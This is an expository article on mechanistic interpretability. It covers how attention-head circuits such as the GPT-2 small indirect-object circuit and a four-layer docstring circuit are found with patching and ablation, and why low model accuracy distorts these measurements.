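# Mechanistic interpretability of small and low-accuracy transformers on simple tasks

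## Transformer components, circuits and the question about weak models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers measure a network's internal parts while it runs, and change those parts to see how the answer changes. Most of the networks they study are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Since about 2021 they have matched many parts of transformers to specific jobs, such as copying a name or finding an earlier occurrence of a word, mostly in models that perform the chosen task well. It is less clear what they would find by applying the same methods to a model that is very small, stopped training early or often gives the wrong answer. A natural guess is that the parts of such a model have vaguer jobs. Whether this is true depends on what the parts are and how they combine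 to produce an answer.

### How a transformer scores the next word

A language model reads a text and scores every token in a fixed vocabulary as a possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers often study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For each token in the prompt, the model looks up a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The result is the start of the residual stream at that position. Every later component reads the stream and adds a vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes to it stays available to later layers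 unless some component cancels it.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each attention layer has 12 attention heads that work in parallel, so the model has 144 in total. Researchers usually label a head by its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

A head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Its work has two separable parts: where to look, and what to copy from there. To settle where to look, the head computes a "query" vector from the stream at the current position and a "key" vector from every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights add up to one. A head "attends" to the tokens that get most of its weight. What it copies depends on a second pair of matrices,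 which read the stream at the attended positions and convert it into the vector that the head adds at the current one. Written out, the output of a head at position *i* is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *x* is the residual stream, *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, the four *W*s are matrices of learned weights, and the softmax function turns raw match scores into weights that sum to one.

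The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the stream's vector, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, then compresses the result and adds it back to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that heads usually move and combine information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts.

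After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Because the stream is a running sum, each logit is also a sum (ignoring a rescaling step just before the final matrix). In GPT-2 small, the starting vector, the 144 heads and the 12 MLPs each add a positive or negative amount to every token's logit, and the totals determine whether the model gets a question right.

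### Circuits, and what counts as specialisation

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a model as a graph, with components as nodes and the information that passes between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they replace the output of every head outside it with an average over similar prompts, then compare the result with that of the full model. A proposed circuit is therefore a hypothesis about one task, and it may include too few components or too many.

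A single component is specialised to the degree that it has a distinct function that affects the output. Evidence of specialisation has to come from intervening on the component. Early researchers often inferred a head's function from its attention pattern. A head that links verbs to their objects, for example, appears to parse grammar. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how this practice lost credibility. Researchers found that they could change attention patterns drastically without changing the model's predictions, and that removing some heads with large attention weights had almost no effect on performance.

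Showing that a model performs worse without a component also doesn't establish that the component has a distinct job, because everything the model does may depend on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in five models and finds that knocking out another task's circuit lowers accuracy on a task about as much as knocking out the task's own circuit.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

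The best-known circuit performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The 26 heads of the circuit do something close to this.

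| Class | Heads | Works at | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | signals that the name occurred before, and where |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | stores the fact that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | finds "went" through that stored fact, and sends the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
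| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | copies "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record the first one's position. Previous token heads and induction heads together provide the same information in two steps. Previous token heads copy information about each token into the next position, so the residual stream at "went" contains information about "John". Induction heads at the second "John" then match that information and attend to "went". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens: given A B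 … A, the head attends to B and raises B's logit. In ordinary text, this continues earlier patterns. Predicting another "went" would not help in the IOI task, where the heads' output instead indicates the position of the first "John".

S-inhibition heads (S for subject) at the final "to" attend to the second "John" and pass the pointer from there into the queries of the name movers, which steers their attention away from "John". The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated their effects by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals were false. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where a true signal counts as +1 and a reversed one as −1, so position evidently matters more. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to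 −3.16, meaning the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

In the last step, three name mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name and copy what they attend to. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers ran many names through the heads' copying matrices. The input name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

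The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained this in *Copy Suppression* by studying one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. When earlier components already predict a token that has appeared in the prompt, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. It improves the model's predictions overall, though a head specialised in it can make a particular task harder.

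Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers and lost only 5% of the logit difference, because other heads had taken over the copying. Some of the compensation occurs because the negative heads stop suppressing "Mary" when it is no longer strongly predicted. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to this effect. Backup heads make specialisation harder to measure, since removing a head with a clear function can have little apparent effect.

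Even this circuit is incomplete. It keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The circuit also leaves the MLPs intact, and the model relies on them for this task. Without the first MLP, GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

### Why small models and simple tasks

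Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, because large models were too complicated to analyze in full. Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it occurs in real language use and a short, understandable procedure can solve it. They compare such narrow cases to model organisms in biology, which are studied for lessons that apply to other species.

Researchers hope that parts found in small models recur in larger ones, and sometimes they do. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The paper calls a head a successor head if it favours the next item for more than half of a fixed list of numbers, days, months and letters. The one examined most closely, 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, also helps to complete acronyms, so a head with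 a distinct function can have other functions too. Other parts may carry over less well. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with a direct effect on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "streetlight interpretability" for choosing tasks that are simple to define and study, and warns that this makes arbitrary tasks look easier to analyze than they are. A related bias matters more for weak models. If researchers study a model on tasks it has nearly mastered, such as IOI for GPT-2 small, then the evidence that heads have clearly defined roles comes largely from cases where the model succeeds.

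### Does a weak model have vaguer components?

A high error rate might be a symptom of attention heads that lack clear, separate roles, since such roles take capacity and training to develop. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), relations interfere with each other when they share too few dimensions, and spreading the work over several heads reduces the interference until each head becomes too small to do its part. A model short of capacity might then have overlapping heads that each do several jobs badly. A shortage of data could have a similar effect. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found that heads for syntactic relations emerge in BERT, an older language model, as the training set grows.

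The other expectation is that accuracy can change a great deal while the components stay the same, because accuracy depends only on whether the right token has the highest total. Wang and colleagues produced such a case by adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" to the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, although its weights had not changed. This is probably because the heads that flag repeated names now had two to flag, but Wang and colleagues did not fully trace the cause.

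The scoring rule also matters. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts and counted an answer as correct only if the right name was the top-scoring continuation, so "Mary" had to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, not just "John". Accuracy was 79.7%. Of the 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small has the best-documented division of labour among attention heads in the field, so an accuracy figure like this need not mean that a model's heads lack distinct roles. The errors may also arise outside the known circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that IOI circuits that reproduce nearly all of the model's right answers fail to reproduce most of its wrong ones.

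An example from Elhage and colleagues does not fit neatly with either expectation. In a one-layer transformer, a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because it cannot represent the three words jointly. The model's small size causes this mistake, but the head's function is still clear.

A model can therefore be "weak" in three ways. A small model has few layers, heads or parameters. An undertrained model has had too little data or too few training steps. An inaccurate model gives wrong answers on a particular set of prompts under a particular scoring rule. These conditions often occur together, but one can occur without the others. A two-layer transformer without MLPs is small but can still form induction heads. A one-layer transformer cannot, however long it trains, because the mechanism needs a head in one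 layer to feed a head in a later one. A much larger model also lacks induction heads early in training, since Olsson and colleagues saw them develop abruptly, along with in-context learning, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. GPT-2 small is fully trained and has all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, yet it fails 93% of the time when the prompt mentions "the keys".

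## How a component's function is measured, and what low accuracy does to the measurement

To learn what an attention head does, researchers usually start with a prompt that the model answers correctly, interfere with the head, and measure how much the model's performance drops. A model that is often wrong starts with lower performance, which has less room to drop. This arithmetic limit causes much of the difficulty, and it can make a head with a clear function appear to have none.

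### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers copy a component's activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace the output of one component, such as an MLP, with the saved version. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles this information.

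Patching can find only components that behave differently on the two prompts. A patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" locates the components that distinguish the two politicians, but misses those that establish that the answer is a country. For the same reason, patching can miss the cause of an error. Suppose GPT-2 small fails on IOI prompts about "the keys" because some word that is not a name gets the highest score. Patching between two such prompts with the names swapped would not locate the cause, because it is present in both runs.

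The direction of copying also matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can give completely different results. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which are necessary for it. If the answer requires two heads together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either head is enough alone, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one has no effect. Heads that depend on each other in series resemble the first case, and backup heads resemble the second, but backup is usually partial. In one result that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up about 70% of a lost effect, leaving 30%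 visible.

Whether activation patching detects a specialised head can depend on which word is changed. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to rediscover the known IOI heads in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. When they changed the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three name mover heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. A head that patching misses in a weak model may therefore still exist.

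An ordinary patch also changes everything downstream of the component. It does not reveal whether a head affects the answer directly or by way of another head. Path patching isolates a single route. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, describe the steps for a "sender" head and a "receiver":

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations of both runs.
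2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered run, while holding every other head at its original output. Record the receiver's activation.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Researchers start with the heads that affect the logits directly, then look for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards through the model. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit this way.

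### Kinds of ablation

Ablation is cruder than patching with a matched prompt. Researchers replace a component's output with something uninformative and measure how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Later layers may never have received such an input in training, so the model can break even when the component was unimportant. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses its output on a corrupted prompt, so it is the same operation as noising. Optimal ablation uses constants that researchers train to keep the ablated model's output close to the full model's.

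The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its experiments with both and finds that the accuracy drops correlate at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs at its main settings. All five models in that comparison were above chance on every task, so the agreement may not extend to models that barely perform a task.

Adding random noise to the input is riskier. Zhang and Nanda did this to the second "John" and found that it disrupted the mechanism they were studying. The name movers normally attend mostly to "Mary", but with the noise they split their attention between "Mary" (a weight of 0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' signals then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when a real name had been swapped in instead. In a weak model, where nobody knows the mechanism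 in advance, damage from the method could easily be mistaken for a lack of specialisation.

### Estimating the importance of every connection

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Testing them one at a time is slow, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge from component *u* to component *v* the score

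$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s)$$

where *z* is the output of *u* on the clean prompt *s*, *z′* is its output on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient describes how the loss *L* responds to the input of *v*. The loss can simply be the logit difference with its sign reversed. One run on the corrupted prompt, plus one run forwards and one backwards on the clean prompt, are enough to score all the edges.

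Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and the estimate fails where small changes in the activation don't affect the output. Suppose a component's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output equals the activation up to a ceiling of 1. Replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but a tiny change around 2 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and EAP assigns the component no importance.

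Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient for each blend, and uses the average:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

Here *e* and *e′* are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and *m* is the number of blends. Hanna and colleagues chose five. In the example with the ceiling, assuming the activation varies linearly with the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the rest, so it averages 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives an estimated effect of −0.8, much closer to the true effect of −1.

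Hanna and colleagues build a circuit from the scores by greedily adding the edges with the largest absolute scores, which keeps components that have a strong negative effect. They then check whether the circuit reproduces the model's performance. On many tasks, EAP-IG gave more faithful circuits than EAP, although direct patching, which is slow, sometimes beat both. The scores are estimates, and different attribution methods can select rather different circuits for the same task.

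EAP-IG has a further advantage for inaccurate models because its loss can be the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The target is then the model's own output, right or wrong, so researchers don't need to choose a correct answer to trace. Plain EAP cannot use this loss because the unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, and so is the gradient. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), all these variants still require a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, which is easy to write for template sentences and harder for ordinary text.

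### Functional scores and overlap

Patching and ablation show that a head matters for a task. Researchers use functional scores to find out what it does. Tigges and colleagues collected several from earlier papers:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Previous token | average attention to the token just before |
| Duplicate token | average attention to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy |
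| Copying | share of names that are among the five top-scoring tokens after passing through the head's copying matrices |
| Succession | share of items, such as "Tuesday", for which the head raises the next item above all others on the list |
| Copy suppression | share of the head's effect on the output that copy suppression explains |

To measure how much of an attention head's effect is copy suppression, researchers compare two ablations on ordinary text. They first replace the head's output with its average and measure the KL divergence from the normal model. Then they repeat the measurement with only the head's copy-suppressing behaviour left in place. If the divergence falls from 1.0 to 0.25, copy suppression explains 75% of the head's effect.

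None of these scores requires the model to be good at a particular task. A model at chance on IOI can still contain a head with a high induction score on repeated random tokens. This makes the scores very useful for studying weak models, but the first three measure only attention patterns, not the head's effect on the output. For this reason, Tigges and colleagues counted a head as part of the IOI mechanism only if it scored above 10% on its functional test and ablating it lowered the logit difference. The second condition again depends on the model's performance.

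To compare circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 20 heads with 10 in common have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. The index depends heavily on circuit size. Two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would have an index of about 0.1, and two random sets of 72 heads about 0.33. A 26-head circuit and a 52-head circuit that fully contains it have an index of only 0.5. If noise in a weak model changes the size of the estimated circuit, the index will fall even though the mechanism has stayed the same. High overlap also doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits could share most of their components with a reference circuit and still reproduce the model's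 behaviour less well than EAP-IG circuits did.

### Three scores that can disagree

All these measurements require a score for the model's output, usually accuracy, logit difference or the probability of the right answer. Different scores can rank the same components in different orders.

Take a model that chooses between two names. On half the prompts the right name leads by 4 logits, and on the other half by only 0.2. One head contributes 2 logits to the lead on the easy prompts and nothing elsewhere. Another contributes 0.4 on the close prompts and nothing elsewhere. Removing each head in turn has these effects, averaged over all prompts:

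| | Logit difference | Accuracy | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for easy prompts | falls by 1.0 | no change | falls by 5 points |
| Head for close prompts | falls by 0.2 | falls by 50 points | falls by 5 points |

The head for easy prompts is five times as important as the other head when measured by logit difference, equally important when measured by probability, and unimportant when measured by accuracy. The results differ because accuracy changes only when the logit difference changes sign, and probability is most sensitive when the logit difference is near zero. An inaccurate model usually has many prompts with a small logit difference, so its results depend more on the choice of metric.

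Zhang and Nanda found that probability and logit difference gave different results when they patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on factual prompts. Effects at the last token of the subject (the end of "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in") were 4.33 times as large as those at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. The model answered just 49% of these prompts correctly.

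Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide heads that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names in IOI prompts, the original answer's average probability in the corrupted run was already 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching the negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to pass their threshold, though the head stood out clearly by logit difference. The same problem would arise in a weak model that rarely gives the right answer much probability.

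For these reasons Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference. It is also unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which does not help to choose between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* nevertheless reports ablation results as accuracy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both metrics but argues that logit difference better reflects whether a patch has worked. However, a logit difference between two names does not show whether a third word outscores both. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) therefore used both logits and probabilities to study multiple-choice questions in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*.

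### Why faithfulness becomes unstable

To compare whole circuits across tasks with different scales, researchers convert a circuit's score, with everything else ablated, into a normalised faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{empty-circuit score}}{\text{model score} - \text{empty-circuit score}}$$

The empty-circuit score is the model's score with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than this has *F* = 0, and one that matches the full model has *F* = 1.

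The denominator of *F* is the difference between the working model's score and the fully ablated model's score, which is small when the model is weak. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. If the fully ablated model scores 0, an error of 0.1 in the circuit's score changes *F* by 0.1/3.5, or 0.03. In a model with a logit difference of 0.5, where the right name is only 1.6 times as likely, the same error changes *F* by 0.2. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. In the weaker model, a circuit exactly at that threshold could have a measured *F* anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0.

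Errors in the model's own score have a similar effect. Suppose a circuit scores 90% of the model's logit difference in both the strong and the weak model, and the measured model score is off by up to 0.1. Then *F* lies between 0.88 and 0.93 for the strong model and between 0.75 and 1.13 for the weak one. Errors of this size are plausible. If logit differences have a standard deviation of about 1 across prompts, an average over 70 prompts, the number Tigges and colleagues used for IOI, has a standard error of 0.12. Running the circuit and the model on the same prompts cancels part of the error. Without that cancellation, and if the spread is the same for both models, the weak model needs 49 times as many prompts as the strong one to measure *F* with the same precision.

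A model's average logit difference can also be 0 even when something in the model strongly affects every prompt. This happens if the right name's logit is 3 higher than the wrong name's on half the prompts and 3 lower on the other half. If the empty score is also 0, *F* is undefined. Tigges and colleagues note that the circuits they found at early checkpoints, where performance was poor, are generally not meaningful. Their remark is about the circuits, and those checkpoints may already contain heads with recognisable functions.

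Researchers can make *F* less sensitive to error by choosing different corrupted prompts. If they replace the second "John" with a third name, neither original name has an advantage and the empty score is near 0. If they instead swap the two names' roles, the model should prefer "John" by about as much as it preferred "Mary" in the original prompt. The weak model's empty score is then about −0.5, which doubles the denominator, so an error of 0.1 moves *F* by only 0.1.

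A checkpoint can be almost perfectly accurate and still give an unstable *F* because the denominator is too small. Wiegreffe and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's performance on a simple multiple-choice task about colours during training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, its accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100%, but the gaps between the answers' logits were still small and grew much wider only with further training.

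Even in a strong model, a circuit's *F* depends on the ablation method. Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and measured an *F* of 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. A much sparser automatically trained circuit reached 1.486 with mean ablation and 1.002 with resample ablation. *F* can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's score. Error agreement, the share of the model's wrong answers that a circuit reproduces, is a separate measure.

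### Floor effects and the selection of correct prompts

On a four-option task, guessing gives 25% accuracy. If ablating a component reduces a model to guessing, accuracy falls by 70 points for a model that started at 95%, but by only 2 points for one that started at 27%. With 200 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy of 27% is about 3 points, so the drop from removing even a vital component could be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

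*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures the "necessity" of circuits in checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Necessity is the extra accuracy the model loses when researchers ablate the circuit rather than a random set of similar components, divided by the model's normal accuracy. For most of training the model was near chance on several tasks, "leaving little room for ablation to do measurable damage". In a final training phase, accuracy rose from 27% to 60% on easy science questions and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice task about colours. Only then could ablation lower accuracy by much. On the colour task, removing the largest circuit lowered accuracy to between 28% and 30%, while removing a random set of the same size left it between 38% and 63%. Measured necessity can therefore rise during training because accuracy has more room to fall, whether or not the components' specialisation changes.

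Ablated models sometimes score below chance because they stop naming any of the four options. If researchers count these outputs as wrong, ablation may appear to remove the model's ability to choose an option when it has removed only the ability to answer in the expected format.

Researchers often leave out weak cases. Hanna and colleagues omitted tasks that were too hard for GPT-2 small. On a task about word categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", they also dropped every prompt on which the model gave the right answers less than 0.1 more probability than the wrong ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed the best model of each family, all more than 20 points above chance, and patched only between pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly. This suits their question of how successful models do the task, but it can't show whether the same components were active,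 inactive or outweighed by other components when the model failed.

A correct answer also does not prove that the mechanism worked. If a model scores 55% on a four-option task, over a quarter of its correct answers may be lucky guesses. How much this matters depends on how the model reached 55%.

### Three ways to score 55%

Three imaginary models each answer 55% of a set of questions correctly. The questions are in the format that Wiegreffe and colleagues used, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" followed by four colours labelled A to D.

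A *patchy* model has a perfect mechanism for 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55.

A *chain* model needs three specialised steps. It retrieves "yellow" from the sentence, finds the line that lists yellow, and outputs that line's letter. Each step works 73.7% of the time, independently of the others, and the model guesses if any of them fails. All three work on 0.737³, or 40%, of the questions, and correct guesses on the rest again bring accuracy to 55%.

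A *faint-signal* model has the same weak preference for the right answer on every question. Each option's score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the right option gets an extra amount *d*. The chance that the right option has the highest of the four scores is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For *d* = 1 this is 0.552, so a signal of one noise standard deviation gives almost exactly the same accuracy.

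Ablation alone would not reliably distinguish the three models. Removing the patchy model's mechanism lowers its accuracy to 25%, and so does removing any one of the chain model's three steps. Each of those three removals lowers accuracy by 30 points, so the drops add up to 90, although the chain model was only 30 points above chance to begin with. In the faint-signal model, if one head supplies the whole signal, removing it also lowers accuracy to 25%. If ten heads each supply a tenth, removing one lowers accuracy to about 52%, assuming the noise stays the same.

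Results on individual questions can help distinguish these models. Wiegreffe and colleagues presented every question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. The patchy model would get about 40% of questions right in all four versions and would be right about a quarter of the time on the rest. If it always picked "A" when it did not know, it would get each of those remaining questions right in exactly one version. The faint-signal model, with fresh noise in each version, would get only about 9% of questions right all four times. The chain model would also get about 9% if its steps fail at random, but about 40% if they always fail on the same questions.

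Patching can identify the chain model. Researchers would copy a step's output from a run in which that step and all earlier ones had worked. Patching in the correct output of the first step raises accuracy to 66%, because only two steps can still fail. Patching the second step's output raises it to 80%, and patching the third's raises it to 100%. The patchy model has no partial result to repair on the questions it guesses. In the faint-signal model, copying in the signal from another question with the same answer would change little, since the signal is equally weak there.

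The models also differ in the right option's lead over the highest-scoring wrong option. The patchy and chain models have a clear lead on the 40% of questions that they solve, and an essentially random gap on the rest. In the faint-signal model, the lead averages only 0.15 standard deviations over all questions. If researchers keep only the questions it answers correctly, the average rises to about 1.05, because they have selected the cases in which noise helped the right option. This selection distorts the measurement less in the patchy model, where 73% of the correct answers come from the mechanism. Requiring correct answers to two versions of each question, as researchers do for patching, raises that share to 91%. They would then describe the mechanism accurately, but learn nothing about the 60% of questions on which it doesn't operate.

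The patchy and chain models have components as specialised as those of a perfect model, and a single head with one clear function can also produce a faint signal. The version with ten heads is the hardest to judge. Removing one of those heads would change about six of 200 answers, which looks like the vague division of labour one might expect from a weak model. Functional scores would be needed to tell whether the ten heads perform one recognisable function together or no particular function.

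## Small models taken apart one at a time

One real model comes close to the 55% accuracy of those imaginary ones. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained it on ordinary text and Python code, and it has four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) traces how this model does a task it gets right 56% of the time. Other researchers have analyzed even smaller models that do their task perfectly. If low accuracy came from vague components, the heads of the docstring model should be clearly harder to describe than those of the perfect models.

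### The docstring circuit

A docstring is the description at the top of a Python function. One common style gives each argument its own line, starting with ":param" and the argument's name, in the same order as the function's definition. Suppose the definition lists load, size, files and last, and the docstring already has lines for load and size. After the next ":param", the model should predict "files", and it does so about 75% of the time. Heimersheim and Janiak found this task by searching code for passages that the four-layer model predicted much better than a similar three-layer one.

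A model could predict "files" by looking up which argument comes after "size" in the definition. It could also count lines and give the third argument on the third line, or rule out the arguments that have already appeared twice and pick the earliest one left. Heimersheim and Janiak were quite certain that the model both looks up the next argument and counts lines. To study the lookup alone, they added names to the definition so that the other methods would give wrong answers. Accuracy then fell to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing. On average, the right argument's logit was only 0.5 higher than the highest logit among the wrong arguments.

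The model's weights were the same for both versions of the task, so its heads cannot have become less specialised when accuracy fell from 75% to 56%. Some of the extra errors may come from the line-counting mechanism, which still works but now leads to the wrong argument. Heimersheim and Janiak did not test this.

They traced the lookup by noising, on batches of 50 prompts. They replaced the right argument, the arguments before it in the definition, or the arguments in the docstring with random words. Each replacement removes a different piece of information. In the example, the route is:

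1. At "size" in the docstring, head 0.2 attends to the ":param" just before it and leaves a record of it.
2. At the final ":param", head 1.4 matches that record, attends to "size" and copies it to the final position. This is an ordinary induction mechanism.
3. At the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 attends back to "size" and copies it to the comma.
4. At "files" in the definition, head 2.0 attends to the comma and copies the information there. The stream at "files" now contains a record that "size" came before.
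5. At the final ":param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the "size" from step 2 with the "size" from step 4. They attend to "files" and copy it to the output.

Head 0.2 is the least certain part, since its identification rests on attention patterns and one quick patching experiment.

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 do the same kind of work as the name movers in GPT-2 small. The evidence is causal, since the logit difference dropped when Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a run that lacked the right argument. However, the heads prefer the right argument only weakly, attending to it about twice as much as to each of the others. With six arguments, such a head would give the right one 2/7 of its attention and each of the others 1/7. If it copies all names equally well, the right argument gains only a seventh of the advantage that full attention would give it. The docstring model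 therefore looks most like the faint-signal model of the previous section, in which a component with a clear function has a small effect. Average attention can't confirm this resemblance, because the heads might attend sharply on some prompts and evenly on others.

Head 1.4 appears twice in the list, with a different function each time. Heimersheim and Janiak checked this on short artificial prompts made of a special token, three unrelated words and the same token again. When the special token was "param", head 1.4 attended from the second "param" to the word after the first, as an induction head does. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. When it was almost any other word, the head attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which usually means that a head is inactive.

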